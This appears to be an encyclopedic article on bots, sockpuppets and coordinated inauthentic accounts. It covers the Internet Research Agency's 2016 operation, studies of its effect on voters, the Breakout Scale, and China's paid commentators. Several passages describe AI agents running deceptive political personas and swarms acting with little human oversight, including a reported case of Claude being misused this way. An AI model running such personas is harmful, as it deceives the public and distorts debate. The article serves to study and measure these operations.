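# Bots, AI personas and coordinated fake accounts on social platforms

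## What fake accounts do and how their reach is measured

A fake account on a social platform shows other users a false identity. Governments, companies, political campaigns and private individuals have run such accounts, often hundreds at a time, to sway public debate on services such as Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). An organised effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it is called an *influence operation*. One made to look like spontaneous public support is usually called *astroturfing*, after a brand of artificial grass. For most of the history of these operations, people wrote the posts or simple scripts repeated them. Since about 2023, operators have increasingly used AI to write the posts and sometimes to run the accounts.

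### Kinds of account

Many fake accounts are run by people, though news reports often call them all bots. A *bot* is an account whose posting is wholly or mostly controlled by software. *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) gives nearly the same definition, which doesn't depend on intent, so an account that automatically posts earthquake alerts is also a bot. A *sockpuppet* is a fake account that a person runs by hand while hiding who they are. Both kinds of account can present a *persona*, meaning an invented name, history and character.

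Many accounts are partly automated and partly run by a person. Researchers call them cyborgs, but Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) point out in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* that nobody has settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg. Someone who schedules a week of posts in advance might count, and so might a broadcaster whose account publishes headlines automatically with an occasional human check. In the 2017 British general election, some voters volunteered their real profiles for automated political messaging. Any count of bots therefore depends on which of these accounts it includes. Gorwa and Guilbeault also note that one of the most quoted figures, that bots produce more than half of web traffic, refers to search-engine crawlers and similar programs that never communicate with people.

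A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given an instruction or part of a conversation, it responds by predicting one word at a time, and the result usually reads as if a person had written it. An *AI agent* is a language model set up to carry out a series of actions on its own, such as opening an account, reading the replies to a post and answering them.

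Older political bots typically posted fixed messages or copied other users' messages in a predictable way, so they could not hold a conversation. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe groups of AI agents that could replace them. These agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied wording, and adjust to people's responses with little human oversight. The researchers acknowledge that part of this description is a projection. But an agent can already argue with a stranger for an hour for very little money, while a sockpuppet operator has to pay a person to do it.

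### Who is speaking, how they behave and what they say

Whether an account is fake is a separate question from whether its posts are false. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) distinguishes manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. Manipulative actors knowingly conceal their identity and purpose. Deceptive behaviour covers techniques that make a few people appear to have the impact of many, such as using automated accounts or rooms full of hired commenters. Harmful content is harmful because of the message itself, for example a false cure or a doctored video. François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour and governments on content. She suspected that governments chose content because it is the part anyone can see.

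Whether an account is fake is independent of whether its content is false. In 2016 Russian military intelligence hacked emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and leaked stolen documents through an invented outlet called DCLeaks. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, recalls in the collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022) that the guitarist Roger Waters, speaking under his own name, repeated a false claim that the White Helmets, a rescue group in Syria, were a "fake organization". A rule against fake accounts would not have applied to Waters, and a rule against false statements might have missed much of DCLeaks.

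The evidence for each part also arrives at a different time. On September 11, 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon realised that the content was a hoax. Investigators later showed that the accounts had coordinated their behaviour to imitate a mounting local panic. François writes that the platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm the actor, a company in Saint Petersburg called the Internet Research Agency. Attribution is slow largely because the platforms hold the relevant records. Their rules are mostly about behaviour, as with Facebook's 2018 term *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's later revisions.

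François concluded from this that a ban on anonymous or pseudonymous accounts would shut vulnerable people out of the conversation and do little to stop the actors who worried her, which were military, intelligence and campaign organisations with money.

### How an operation runs

In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) divide online operations into ten phases, drawing on cases that Meta's investigators handle. Few operations go through all ten, and a shorter sequence is enough for accounts that aim to influence public opinion.

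Operators first create accounts or acquire them second-hand. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute studied 940 accounts that Twitter linked to the Chinese government in 2019. Many had earlier advertised things like Indonesian IT support, then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. His team hypothesized that a proxy had bought them.

Operators then give each persona a face and a biography. More careful operators maintain the same persona on several platforms so that each profile makes the others more believable. Russian military intelligence did this with "Alice Donovan", a supposed writer with Facebook and Twitter accounts who emailed articles to news websites. At least one outlet published "her" work. After journalists exposed the persona, its operators kept up the correspondence and claimed that "she" had deleted her Facebook account for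 safety.

The next step is posting, and a surprising number of operations do little more. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that spread forged documents, once shared a blog post about European politics on a Pakistani civil service forum. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "post and pray". They define "engagement" as any attempt to interact with outsiders, successful or not, so a report that an operation "engaged" an audience may mean only that it used a popular hashtag.

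In the amplification step, the operation's accounts like, share and answer one another's posts. This makes a post look more popular than it is and may also lead a platform's ranking software to show it to more people. On its own, the activity reaches no one outside the operation. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, ran clusters of accounts that mostly shared each other's videos without attracting anyone else.

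The most important step is the last, when a real person with real followers picks up the material. This person may be an ordinary user in a sympathetic group, a journalist looking for a quotation, or a politician. After that, the operators no longer need their fake accounts to spread the message.

### Four claimed harms

The most familiar worry is **persuasion**, where people read the posts and come to believe them. Schroeder and colleagues note that text from language models has shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. However, participants in a laboratory have agreed to read the text, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

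A second harm is **a false impression of what most people think**, which fake accounts can create without good arguments. People adjust their opinions to what their peers appear to believe, and a thousand personas run by one operator look like a thousand people making separate judgements. Schroeder and colleagues add that crowds judge well only when their members judge independently, and the operator has faked that independence. They expect the effect to be weaker where platforms show signs of popularity less prominently.

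**Harassment** is meant to make a journalist, official or activist stop speaking, and the people behind it may not care what the public thinks. A related tactic is to drown people out. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that when Russian activists used Twitter to discuss the presidential election in 2011, bots filled their hashtags with noise. Schroeder and colleagues fear that AI personas could make abuse look like spontaneous criticism for so long that the target withdraws before anyone identifies the campaign.

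The last claim is that fake accounts cause **general distrust**, because people who think any stranger online may be fake discount real ones too. An operation can try to cause this distrust even after it fails. When the Internet Research Agency lost about a hundred Instagram accounts shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections, it announced that these were a small part of its operation and that it had already determined the result. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "perception hacking" and report that the claim was ridiculed. Exaggerated warnings about bots can also cause distrust, and they give governments a pretext for censorship. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite Vietnam, whose government pressed Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had expressed anti-government views.

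### The ladder of evidence

Claims about influence operations confuse several quantities that differ widely. The table lists them in order, and evidence for one does not establish the next. The last column gives figures for a hypothetical operation that runs 2,000 accounts, each posting 50 times a day for 30 days.

| Rung | What it measures | Invented operation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and posts | What the operation put out | 2,000 accounts, 3,000,000 posts |
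| Exposure, or reach | Real people who saw any of it | 200,000 people |
| Organic engagement | Likes, replies and shares from people outside the operation | 600 |
| Changed beliefs | Difference in opinion between people who saw it and similar people who did not | Unknown |
| Changed behaviour | The same comparison for votes, donations or other actions | Unknown |

Suppose an operation publishes three million posts that receive 1.5 million likes, replies and shares, all but 600 of them from its own accounts. Outsiders reacted only once for every 5,000 posts, and a single popular post by a real user can get more than 600 reactions in an afternoon. A newspaper could still accurately report three million posts with 1.5 million reactions, and the operators could report the same totals to whoever pays them.

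Investigators rarely have such complete figures for the middle column of a table like this, because public tools miss much of what happens. In the collection by Jackson and colleagues, the analyst Elise Thomas warned that CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking Facebook posts, might report 342 shares of a link when ordinary users and private groups, which it did not cover, had shared it hundreds or thousands of times more. Fake accounts can also inflate view counts, which makes a post's reach look larger than it is.

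The 600 is also not an upper limit on the operation's effect, since people can read and absorb a post without clicking anything. Engagement can also be misleading, because it can rise when commenters oppose a post. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with the racial justice organisation Color of Change to show its posts to about one million Facebook users. They randomly assigned the posts to appear with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by roughly 43 percent and clicks through to the organisation's website by 15 percent. Supportive comments had little effect.

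By the usual metrics, the hostile comments had helped the organisation. But in a companion survey experiment, similar opposing comments made participants' attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organisation by 7.2 percent. Real users had written all the comments, so the study does not measure the effect of fake accounts, and the results on attitudes and donations come from an online survey panel, not from people using Facebook. Still, it shows that a couple of strangers' comments can influence readers who never reply. It also shows how to get evidence for the upper rungs, by comparing people who saw something with similar people who did not.

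SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous test of influence is the difference between how people behaved and how they would probably have behaved without the operation. By that standard, platform metrics are useful only as steps towards estimating that difference. Covert operations almost never have a control group, so researchers have tried simulation instead. *IO Factory* (2026) describes a simulator that logs messages, visibility and exposure separately. It then adjusts each simulated citizen's views according to how persuasive the message is, how much the citizen trusts its source and how often the citizen has already seen it. Such a simulator can compare campaigns under stated assumptions, but its results depend on the rule its designers chose for how exposure changes opinion.

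### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who have just found a network need a way to assess it without waiting for an experiment. Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for them in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The scale sorts operations into six categories by how many platforms carry the material and how many communities it has entered. A community here is a self-defined group of like-minded people who share a source of news or other content, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities' public statements as well as social media. Most of the examples below are Nimmo's, from his 2022 restatement of the scale.

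| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost each other and nobody else |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | Secondary Infektion, on more than 300 platforms and forums with almost no real engagement |
| Three | Several social media platforms and several communities | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in several countries began sharing it |
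| Four | Mainstream media repeat the material uncritically | The Indian press agency ANI carrying articles from an operation known as Indian Chronicles |
| Five | Celebrities or political candidates amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an Indian Chronicles event |

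The scale rates how far material has spread, not its effect on opinion, so Nimmo deliberately uses the phrase "potential impact". He reasons that an operation can influence only the people it reaches, so obscurity is a sign of failure, but wide reach does not prove that the operation worked. The operation rose from Category Two to Category Five as soon as Corbyn held up the leaked documents, regardless of whether any voters changed their minds.

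One operation can fall into several categories over time. A misspelled Spamouflage video from November 2020 circulated among accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures and stayed at Category Two. Another, about the pandemic in the United States, reached Category Five because Venezuela's foreign minister shared it with 1.7 million followers. Nimmo therefore recommends rating individual episodes and using the rating to decide what to do. Investigators can keep watching a Category One or Two operation. At Category Three, he suggests that they may do better to tell the platforms before going public, because publicity could itself carry the material into the mainstream press.

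Category Six needs the most caution. Nimmo's 2022 version includes operations that pose a credible risk of a real-world effect, and lists as a major incident the storming of the US Congress on January 6, 2021, which followed sustained false claims of election fraud. The category records that action followed a false story. How much the story contributed, among other causes, belongs to the top rung of the ladder. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators a comparative study* finds the same difficulty in all six frameworks it compares. Each involves some speculation about cause and effect, and most don't clearly separate potential impact from actual consequences.

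The scale also works better for operations that seek a large audience than for those that don't. Harassment that drives one reporter offline could succeed completely at Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a similar objection about AI personas that join a community and build relationships instead of trying to go viral. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic had called for new measures for the same reason, after it found a commercial operation using its model Claude to run political personas for clients.

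## Russia's Internet Research Agency and the 2016 US election

The Internet Research Agency, the Saint Petersburg company behind the 2014 chemical hoax in Louisiana, employed several hundred people to post on social media under false identities. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with catering contracts from the Russian government, funded it. From 2014 one of its departments impersonated Americans, and by mid-2016 that department was supporting Donald Trump's presidential campaign and attacking Hillary Clinton's. Special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report for the U.S. Department of Justice and the social media volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) describe the operation in detail. There is little doubt about what the company did, but researchers have had much less evidence on whether it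 changed anyone's vote, and they still disagree.

### Inside the company

In 2015 the company had about 400 employees, who worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms while managers watched them on closed-circuit television. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, recalled that each shift had a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Employees first switched on a service that hid their location, then received the day's "technical tasks", which gave them a news item and the conclusion their comments should reach. Managers penalised anyone who missed the quota or copied old posts. One employee earned about 45,000 rubles ($700) a month, and those who reached the English-language team could earn 65,000 ($1,000).

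The American desk, known as the translator department, grew to more than 80 people by July 2016. Its staff worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and kept lists of US holidays. In June 2014 two employees toured nine states to gather material, after lying on their visa applications about the purpose of the trip. The desk's job was to set Americans against their own government. According to a former employee, managers didn't let it promote Russia or Vladimir Putin, because Americans rarely talk about Russia.

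People wrote these posts, so most of the accounts that Americans remember were sockpuppets, not bots. The company also ran a network of automated Twitter accounts, which repeated messages and pushed hashtags up the rankings. Its manual required every employee who worked on Twitter to help maintain the network and called for bots that looked more like real people.

### Personas on the left and the right

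Employees first posed as individual Americans. From early 2015 they also created Facebook pages and groups, posing as American activists. Some were conservative, such as Being Patriotic and Secured Borders. Others were aimed at Black Americans (Blacktivist), Muslims (United Muslims of America) or gay and transgender people (LGBT United). On Twitter, they ran @TEN_GOP, which they passed off as an unofficial account of Tennessee Republicans, and "Jenna Abrams", a supposed Trump supporter from Virginia with 70,000 followers.

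Most of what these personas posted was harmless. A page called Army of Jesus, with over 216,000 followers, published religious encouragement almost every day in late October 2016. On November 1 it claimed that Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to religious posts. The Senate committee calls posts like the one about Clinton "payload content" and found this pattern throughout the company's output. Only about 6 percent of the company's tweets, 7 percent of its Facebook posts and 18 percent of its Instagram posts named either candidate. The committee warns against taking these figures as a sign that the company had little interest in the election, because the harmless posts built the audience for the payload posts.

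Left-wing and right-wing personas both attacked Clinton. The left-wing ones supported her rival Bernie Sanders or the Green Party's Jill Stein, and some told Black Americans not to vote. The committee found that the company targeted no group more than Black Americans. Over 66 percent of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race.

### Advertisements and rallies

Early news coverage concentrated on the advertisements, which were a minor part of the operation. The company spent about $100,000 over two years on nearly 3,400 Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and roughly a quarter of them had no viewers. Of the 1,519 that people saw before the election, 77 mentioned Clinton or Trump. The unpaid posts reached a much larger audience.

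Employees in Saint Petersburg also organised rallies in the United States. An employee would use a persona to announce an event and send its followers direct messages asking them to attend. The employee then looked for an American willing to coordinate the event, claiming to have another commitment or to be elsewhere in the country. The employee told local journalists to speak to the coordinator, and afterwards posted photographs of the event.

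On May 21, 2016, the Heart of Texas page called a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston. United Muslims of America called a counter-demonstration at the same place and time. Both groups came, and the confrontation turned into verbal attacks. Promoting the two events cost about $200.

Mueller's investigators identified dozens of such rallies, some of which drew few people or none, while others drew hundreds. For a series in Florida that August, the company paid Americans to portray Clinton in a cage on a flatbed truck, and Trump's Facebook account posted about the Miami event. Members of his campaign also shared posts from @TEN_GOP. This amplification puts the operation in Category Five on Nimmo's Breakout Scale. However, Mueller found no evidence that any American knowingly coordinated with the company.

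The rallies are direct evidence that fake accounts changed what some people did, but they do little to show that the accounts changed votes, since most people who attend a pro-Trump rally already support Trump.

### What "126 million people" means

The most quoted figure about the operation, "approximately 126 million" people, comes from Senate testimony in November 2017 by Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch. Facebook estimated that this many people "may have been served" content from one of the agency's pages. It estimated that it had served the agency's posts directly to about 29 million of them. The rest could have received posts because a friend had shared, liked or followed something.

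"Served" means that Facebook's software placed a post in someone's feed. The person may have scrolled past it or not scrolled far enough to see it. Someone who received a single Bible verse from Army of Jesus in two years counts the same as someone who received a hundred attacks on Clinton. The two years also extended well past the election. Facebook estimated that 56 percent of all views of the Internet Research Agency's advertisements came after election day, and the agency published more on Facebook and Instagram after the election than before it. The 126 million is therefore a generous estimate of reach over two years, not a count of voters who read propaganda before they voted.

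Other totals are also easy to misread. The company's Facebook pages collected 76.5 million likes, shares, comments and other reactions, most of which had nothing to do with either candidate. American Facebook users produced nearly nine billion interactions about the election during the 2016 campaign season, more than a hundred times as many. Twitter's figure of 288 million is the number of times tweets were viewed over ten weeks, and one person can account for thousands of those views.

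### Exposure and voting on Twitter in 2016

Testing whether the posts affected anyone requires data on what particular voters received and how their views changed. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) had unusually good data for this in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. It surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected every post from the accounts these people followed over eight months, about 1.2 billion in total, and searched for posts from accounts that Twitter later identified as foreign operations.

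Exposure was common but very uneven. The researchers estimate that 63 percent of American Twitter users, or 32 million people, had at least one of the company's posts in their timeline. But 1 percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of all exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Based on the paper's totals, the least exposed 90 percent received an average of about ten Russian posts each over eight months. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents followed.

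Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. These strong Republicans also had the least room to move towards Trump.

In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's Twitter timeline contained about 4 posts a day from the Internet Research Agency, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations. The median respondent received none from the agency in any week of that month.

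Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April with their later answers to see whether those with more exposure had changed more. The survey covered eight policy issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China, as well as respondents' ideology and how far apart they thought the two candidates were. The researchers also measured changes in candidate preference, including switches from Clinton to a third party or to not voting. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in any of these. They estimated the change in the vote for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, slightly in Clinton's favour, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

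### Attitudes in late 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, had earlier asked the narrower question of whether people who interacted directly with the company's accounts became more polarised. They used survey data from a different experiment, for which YouGov had interviewed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017. All of the respondents visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter identified 4,256 of the company's accounts for the researchers, who could then see which respondents had followed, liked or retweeted those accounts, or had come across them through a friend's mention.

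About 19 percent of respondents had interacted with the accounts in one of these ways. The heaviest users of Twitter, those most interested in politics and those who mainly followed their own side were the most likely to have done so. The main analysis compared only the 44 people whose first interaction fell between the two surveys to 1,106 who had none.

The researchers measured how warmly respondents felt towards the other party and whether they would mind having a member of it as a colleague or relative. They also measured ideology in two ways, and recorded how many political accounts each person followed and what share of these leaned towards the person's own party. Interaction with the company's accounts had no significant association with any of the six outcomes. The result held when the researchers added people who had interacted with the accounts before the first survey. They suggest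 that the company's paid trolls mostly reached people whose views had already hardened.

### How much the null results rule out

Bail and colleagues could have detected a large change in attitudes but not a slight one, so their failure to find an effect doesn't show that there was none. With 44 people in one group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

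Eady and colleagues calculated how large an effect their data could exclude. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is 6 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. This excludes large shifts on these measures. But their panel could not have detected a shift of about 0.01 standard deviations, the effect that targeted advertisements had on opinions in field experiments they cite.

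The same limit matters more for votes. Trump won the Electoral College by about 78,000 votes in three states, or about 0.06 percent of the votes cast nationally, while a single respondent is 0.07 percent of the panel. Eady and colleagues compare their estimate with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they describe as his closest win, but he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. A survey of this size could not show whether the accounts tipped an election that close.

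The study's main voting measure also had little chance of recording a shift towards Trump among the people most exposed to the posts, because they were mainly strong Republicans. A respondent who already preferred Trump in April could not switch to him by November. The study is good evidence that the posts Americans received did not convert many Twitter users, but it gives much less information about how the same posts would affect undecided voters.

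Both teams knew which posts people could have seen but not which ones they looked at, and this kind of error usually makes a real relationship look weaker. Neither team could assign exposure at random, because sending people foreign propaganda during an election to measure its effect would be unethical.

Both studies also cover only Twitter. The company's Instagram accounts collected 187 million interactions, more than twice as many as its Facebook pages, and neither study includes the messages on those two platforms that told Black Americans to stay at home. In PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization among U.S. Twitter* (2019), Bail acknowledged that his team's work could not address the 2016 election and did not examine whether trolls influence public trust or the news cycle.

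### The case that Russia probably mattered

*Cyberwar* (2018), by the political communication scholar Jamieson, makes the fullest argument that Russian efforts decided the election, and it relies heavily on the news cycle. Jamieson concludes that these efforts probably, though not certainly, helped elect Trump. She combines the trolls' posts, polling data and analyses of press coverage with about fifty years of research on how media affect voters.

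Jamieson's argument covers both the Internet Research Agency's operation and Russian military intelligence's hacking of the Clinton campaign and the Democratic Party. Military intelligence released the stolen documents through DCLeaks and then through WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. According to a summary by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which Jamieson directs, she argues that the stolen material shifted the media's agenda. WikiLeaks began publishing the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman on October 7, 2016, the same day that a recording emerged of Trump talking crudely about women. If the leaks kept damaging stories about Clinton in the news for the next month, they could have influenced people who never saw a troll's post.

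The Twitter studies do not test this. Eady and colleagues used the 106 daily posts from news organisations as a benchmark to show how small the trolls' share was. But any news stories about the leaked emails would have been among those posts, so the benchmark may include part of the Russian effort.

Sceptics reply that campaign events seldom matter much. The New York Journal of Books review of *Cyberwar* describes the view that "fundamentals", such as the state of the economy, largely determine an election's result. On this view, everything in the campaign combined, from Clinton's emails to her advantage in advertising, moved the popular vote by roughly a third of a percentage point, and Trump won through a lucky distribution of votes among the states. Bail and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that put the average persuasive effect of political campaigning at zero, and add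 that foreigners writing in a second language should find persuasion even harder.

This reply is stronger against a large effect than against a decisive one. A third of a point is more than 400,000 votes nationally, several times the 78,000 that decided the result. It is also a net figure, so events that helped Trump and events that hurt him partly cancel out. With a margin that narrow, almost anything that favoured Trump could have been decisive, including many things unrelated to Russia. Of Jamieson's two routes, the leaks are the more plausible, because they reached voters through news coverage, which voters saw far more of than the fake accounts' posts. The evidence suggests that the fake accounts alone had a small effect at most, but it can't establish whether a small effect was enough to change the result.

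### How the affair changed beliefs about bots

Many people called the operation a success before anyone had measured its effect. In March 2017 Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, told the Senate committee that Russia had run "the most effective and efficient influence campaign in world history". The *New York Times* called the operation "the Pearl Harbor of the social media age". When Bail and colleagues published in 2019, they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether the agency changed Americans' attitudes or behaviour. Claims of success rested largely on counts of posts and reactions, which don't show whether such changes occurred.

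In January 2018 Twitter said it had found 3,814 accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency and, separately, 50,258 automated accounts connected to the Russian government. People often lumped the two groups together as "bots".

Facebook disclosed the Internet Research Agency's advertisements in September 2017 and later adopted its policy against coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Twitter notified about 1.4 million people that they might have been in contact with the agency's accounts, and it released the data on foreign operations that made both Twitter studies possible. Researchers therefore depended on the platforms to identify the accounts. Eady and colleagues could not check how Twitter had done this, and the Senate committee also relied mainly on the platforms to find Russian activity.

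Later work has complicated the null results without overturning them. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (2022) argues that Bail and colleagues' estimate is confounded because already polarised people were more likely to encounter the company's content. It also cites a working paper which found that users changed the frequency and tone of their tweets after the company's automated accounts contacted them. The working paper's researchers call this finding correlational, and a change in tone on Twitter does not show that a user's vote changed.

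Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, examined how well coordinated accounts spread messages. They mapped who reposted whom in 19 networks from state-backed campaigns, four of them Russian, and simulated a message starting from the campaign's own accounts. At each step, an account holding the message had a fixed chance of passing it to each of its neighbours. They compared the result with messages that started from randomly chosen accounts and from accounts at the well-connected core of the network.

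The influence of coordinated accounts varied greatly between campaigns. In several, they spread the message at least as far as the core accounts did, but in the 2019 British general election they had little effect on how posts spread. One operation's poor performance therefore doesn't mean another will also perform poorly. The simulation measures only how far posts spread, so it can't show whether they persuaded anyone.

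Eady and colleagues also urge caution about applying their result to later operations, which would include the AI-run campaigns and front organisations of 2026. They suggest that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Speculation about Russian interference led many people to question whether Trump had won legitimately. The researchers write that this mistrust may be related to Americans' willingness to believe claims of voter fraud in 2020. They did not test this idea, and their survey ended in 2016, before most Americans had heard of the Internet Research Agency.

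## China's paid commentators and the US military's covert accounts

The Internet Research Agency tried to stir up arguments in a foreign country, while China's government runs a much larger programme aimed at its own citizens. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examined thousands of the programme's posts and found that almost none of them argued with anyone, although most people who wrote about the programme had assumed for years that they did. Its members were called the "50 cent party", after a rumour that the government paid them 5 jiao (about $0.08) for each comment defending it against critics. The US military used its fake accounts to damage rival governments' reputations in countries where the United States competes with them for influence.

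### The Zhanggong emails

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Commentators had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for completing assignments. The archive was a jumble of screenshots, spreadsheets and attachments. Journalists had quoted a few examples, but nobody had analysed the whole archive before King and colleagues, who extracted 43,757 posts from it.

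More than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, produced 99.3 percent of the posts. The researchers found no evidence that anyone earned 50 cents, or anything extra, for writing them. They also looked for signs of automation and concluded that a person had written each post.

They then sorted the posts into five categories: taunting foreign countries, argumentative praise or criticism, uncontroversial praise or suggestions, factual reporting, and cheerleading, which covers patriotic slogans, tributes to revolutionary martyrs and general encouragement. In a random sample of 200 posts, none taunted a foreign country or offered argumentative praise or criticism. Across the whole archive, about 80 percent were cheerleading and 14 percent were uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

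To check whether officials had reported only their blandest work to the propaganda office, the researchers downloaded all 167,977 posts from the 498 accounts in the emails that were active on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Only about 6 percent of the posts were argumentative.

Chinese internet users had mistakenly treated taunts and arguments as signs of a paid commentator. King and colleagues examined posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 cent party, and found that 65 percent were taunts or arguments. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank, none of whom was likely to be a government commentator.

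### From one district to 448 million posts

The researchers had no leaked emails for the rest of China, so they looked for accounts that resembled the known ones. They selected accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post from the local government's Weibo page. In a random sample of 100 counties organised like Zhanggong, 64 percent of the posts from such accounts were cheerleading and about 8 percent were taunts or arguments.

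To test these rules, the team used pseudonymous accounts to pose as ordinary citizens and sent private messages to the suspected commentators. Each message praised a comment and asked whether the writer had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who replied, 59 percent of suspected commentators said yes, compared with 57 percent of known commentators from the leak and 19 percent of accounts that were probably unconnected. The first two figures are close, which suggests that the rules worked, although only 6.5 percent of people replied.

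The estimate of 448 million posts a year comes from scaling up the Zhanggong archive in three steps:

1. The archive contains 30,215 posts from one year. The two rules found 1,031 accounts in the district, of which only 202 appear in the emails. If the emails contain the same share of posts as of accounts, the district produced 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202, or about 154,000 posts.
2. This is 0.53 posts for each internet user in Zhanggong. The same rate across Jiangxi province gives 10.65 million posts.
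3. Dividing 10.65 million by Jiangxi's 14.68 million internet users gives 0.73 posts per user. China had about 618 million internet users, which gives 448 million posts.

The rate rises from 0.53 to 0.73 because the calculation uses two different figures for Jiangxi's internet users. The second step uses about 20 million, an estimate based on national rates of internet access, while the third uses 14.68 million. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to the whole country would give about 328 million posts.

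King and colleagues also calculate that the government fabricated one in every 178 posts on commercial social media, but their own figures imply a rate closer to one in 380. By their estimate, only 212 million of the 448 million fabricated posts appeared on commercial sites, among about 80 billion others, and the rest were comments on government websites. The programme was enormous if other districts resembled Zhanggong, but the total depends heavily on one district and on assumptions that the researchers invite others to adjust.

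### How distraction can work without persuading anyone

The commentators posted in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in July 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated an email at 5:30 p.m. about popular posts about them. By 8 p.m. it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on other topics, such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's slogan, the "China Dream". The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came at Qingming, a festival to honour the dead. Protests have often started around this festival.

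Changing the subject is easier than arguing, because it doesn't require changing anyone's mind. Arguing also keeps the disputed subject in view and gives critics a reason to reply. Even a reader who finds a tribute to revolutionary martyrs dull, or guesses who wrote it, has given it a moment that could have gone to news of the riot. If enough posts distract readers during the few hours when a crowd might gather, fewer people may learn that others are ready to protest.

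King and colleagues argue that the Chinese government mainly fears people taking to the streets. It tolerates a good deal of criticism, partly because complaints help the central leadership judge local officials, and flooding those complaints with counterarguments would make them less informative. It uses censorship and distraction to stop discussions that could lead to protests. Distracting people also angers them less than deleting their posts.

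The researchers considered whether propaganda officials post slogans simply out of habit. The timing of the Shanshan posts is strong evidence against this. The holiday bursts are weaker evidence, since officials would praise martyrs on Martyrs' Day even if they weren't trying to distract anyone. The researchers did not measure how well the posts distract people. One way to test this would be to check whether discussion of an event faded sooner where commentators posted more. That would be better than counting likes, because a post can distract people without getting any.

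Spam has had a similar effect on Chinese-language discussion outside China. During the protests against pandemic lockdowns in November 2022, people who searched Twitter for major Chinese cities found pornography, gambling posts and escort advertisements (Zhang, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, 2026). In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, blamed the Chinese government and said it had a pool of 5 to 10 million old accounts. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) left open who was behind the 2022 spam. Sellers of sexual services have their own reasons to fill popular searches and replies, so the effect on political discussion doesn't prove that a government intended it.

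### Spamouflage and other networks aimed abroad

China's operations abroad are more aggressive. In 2022 the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage attacked Lynas Rare Earths, a mining company that planned a processing plant in Texas. It later attacked two North American companies after they announced new production. China dominates the market for rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, and outside investigators concluded that the network was trying to damage China's competitors.

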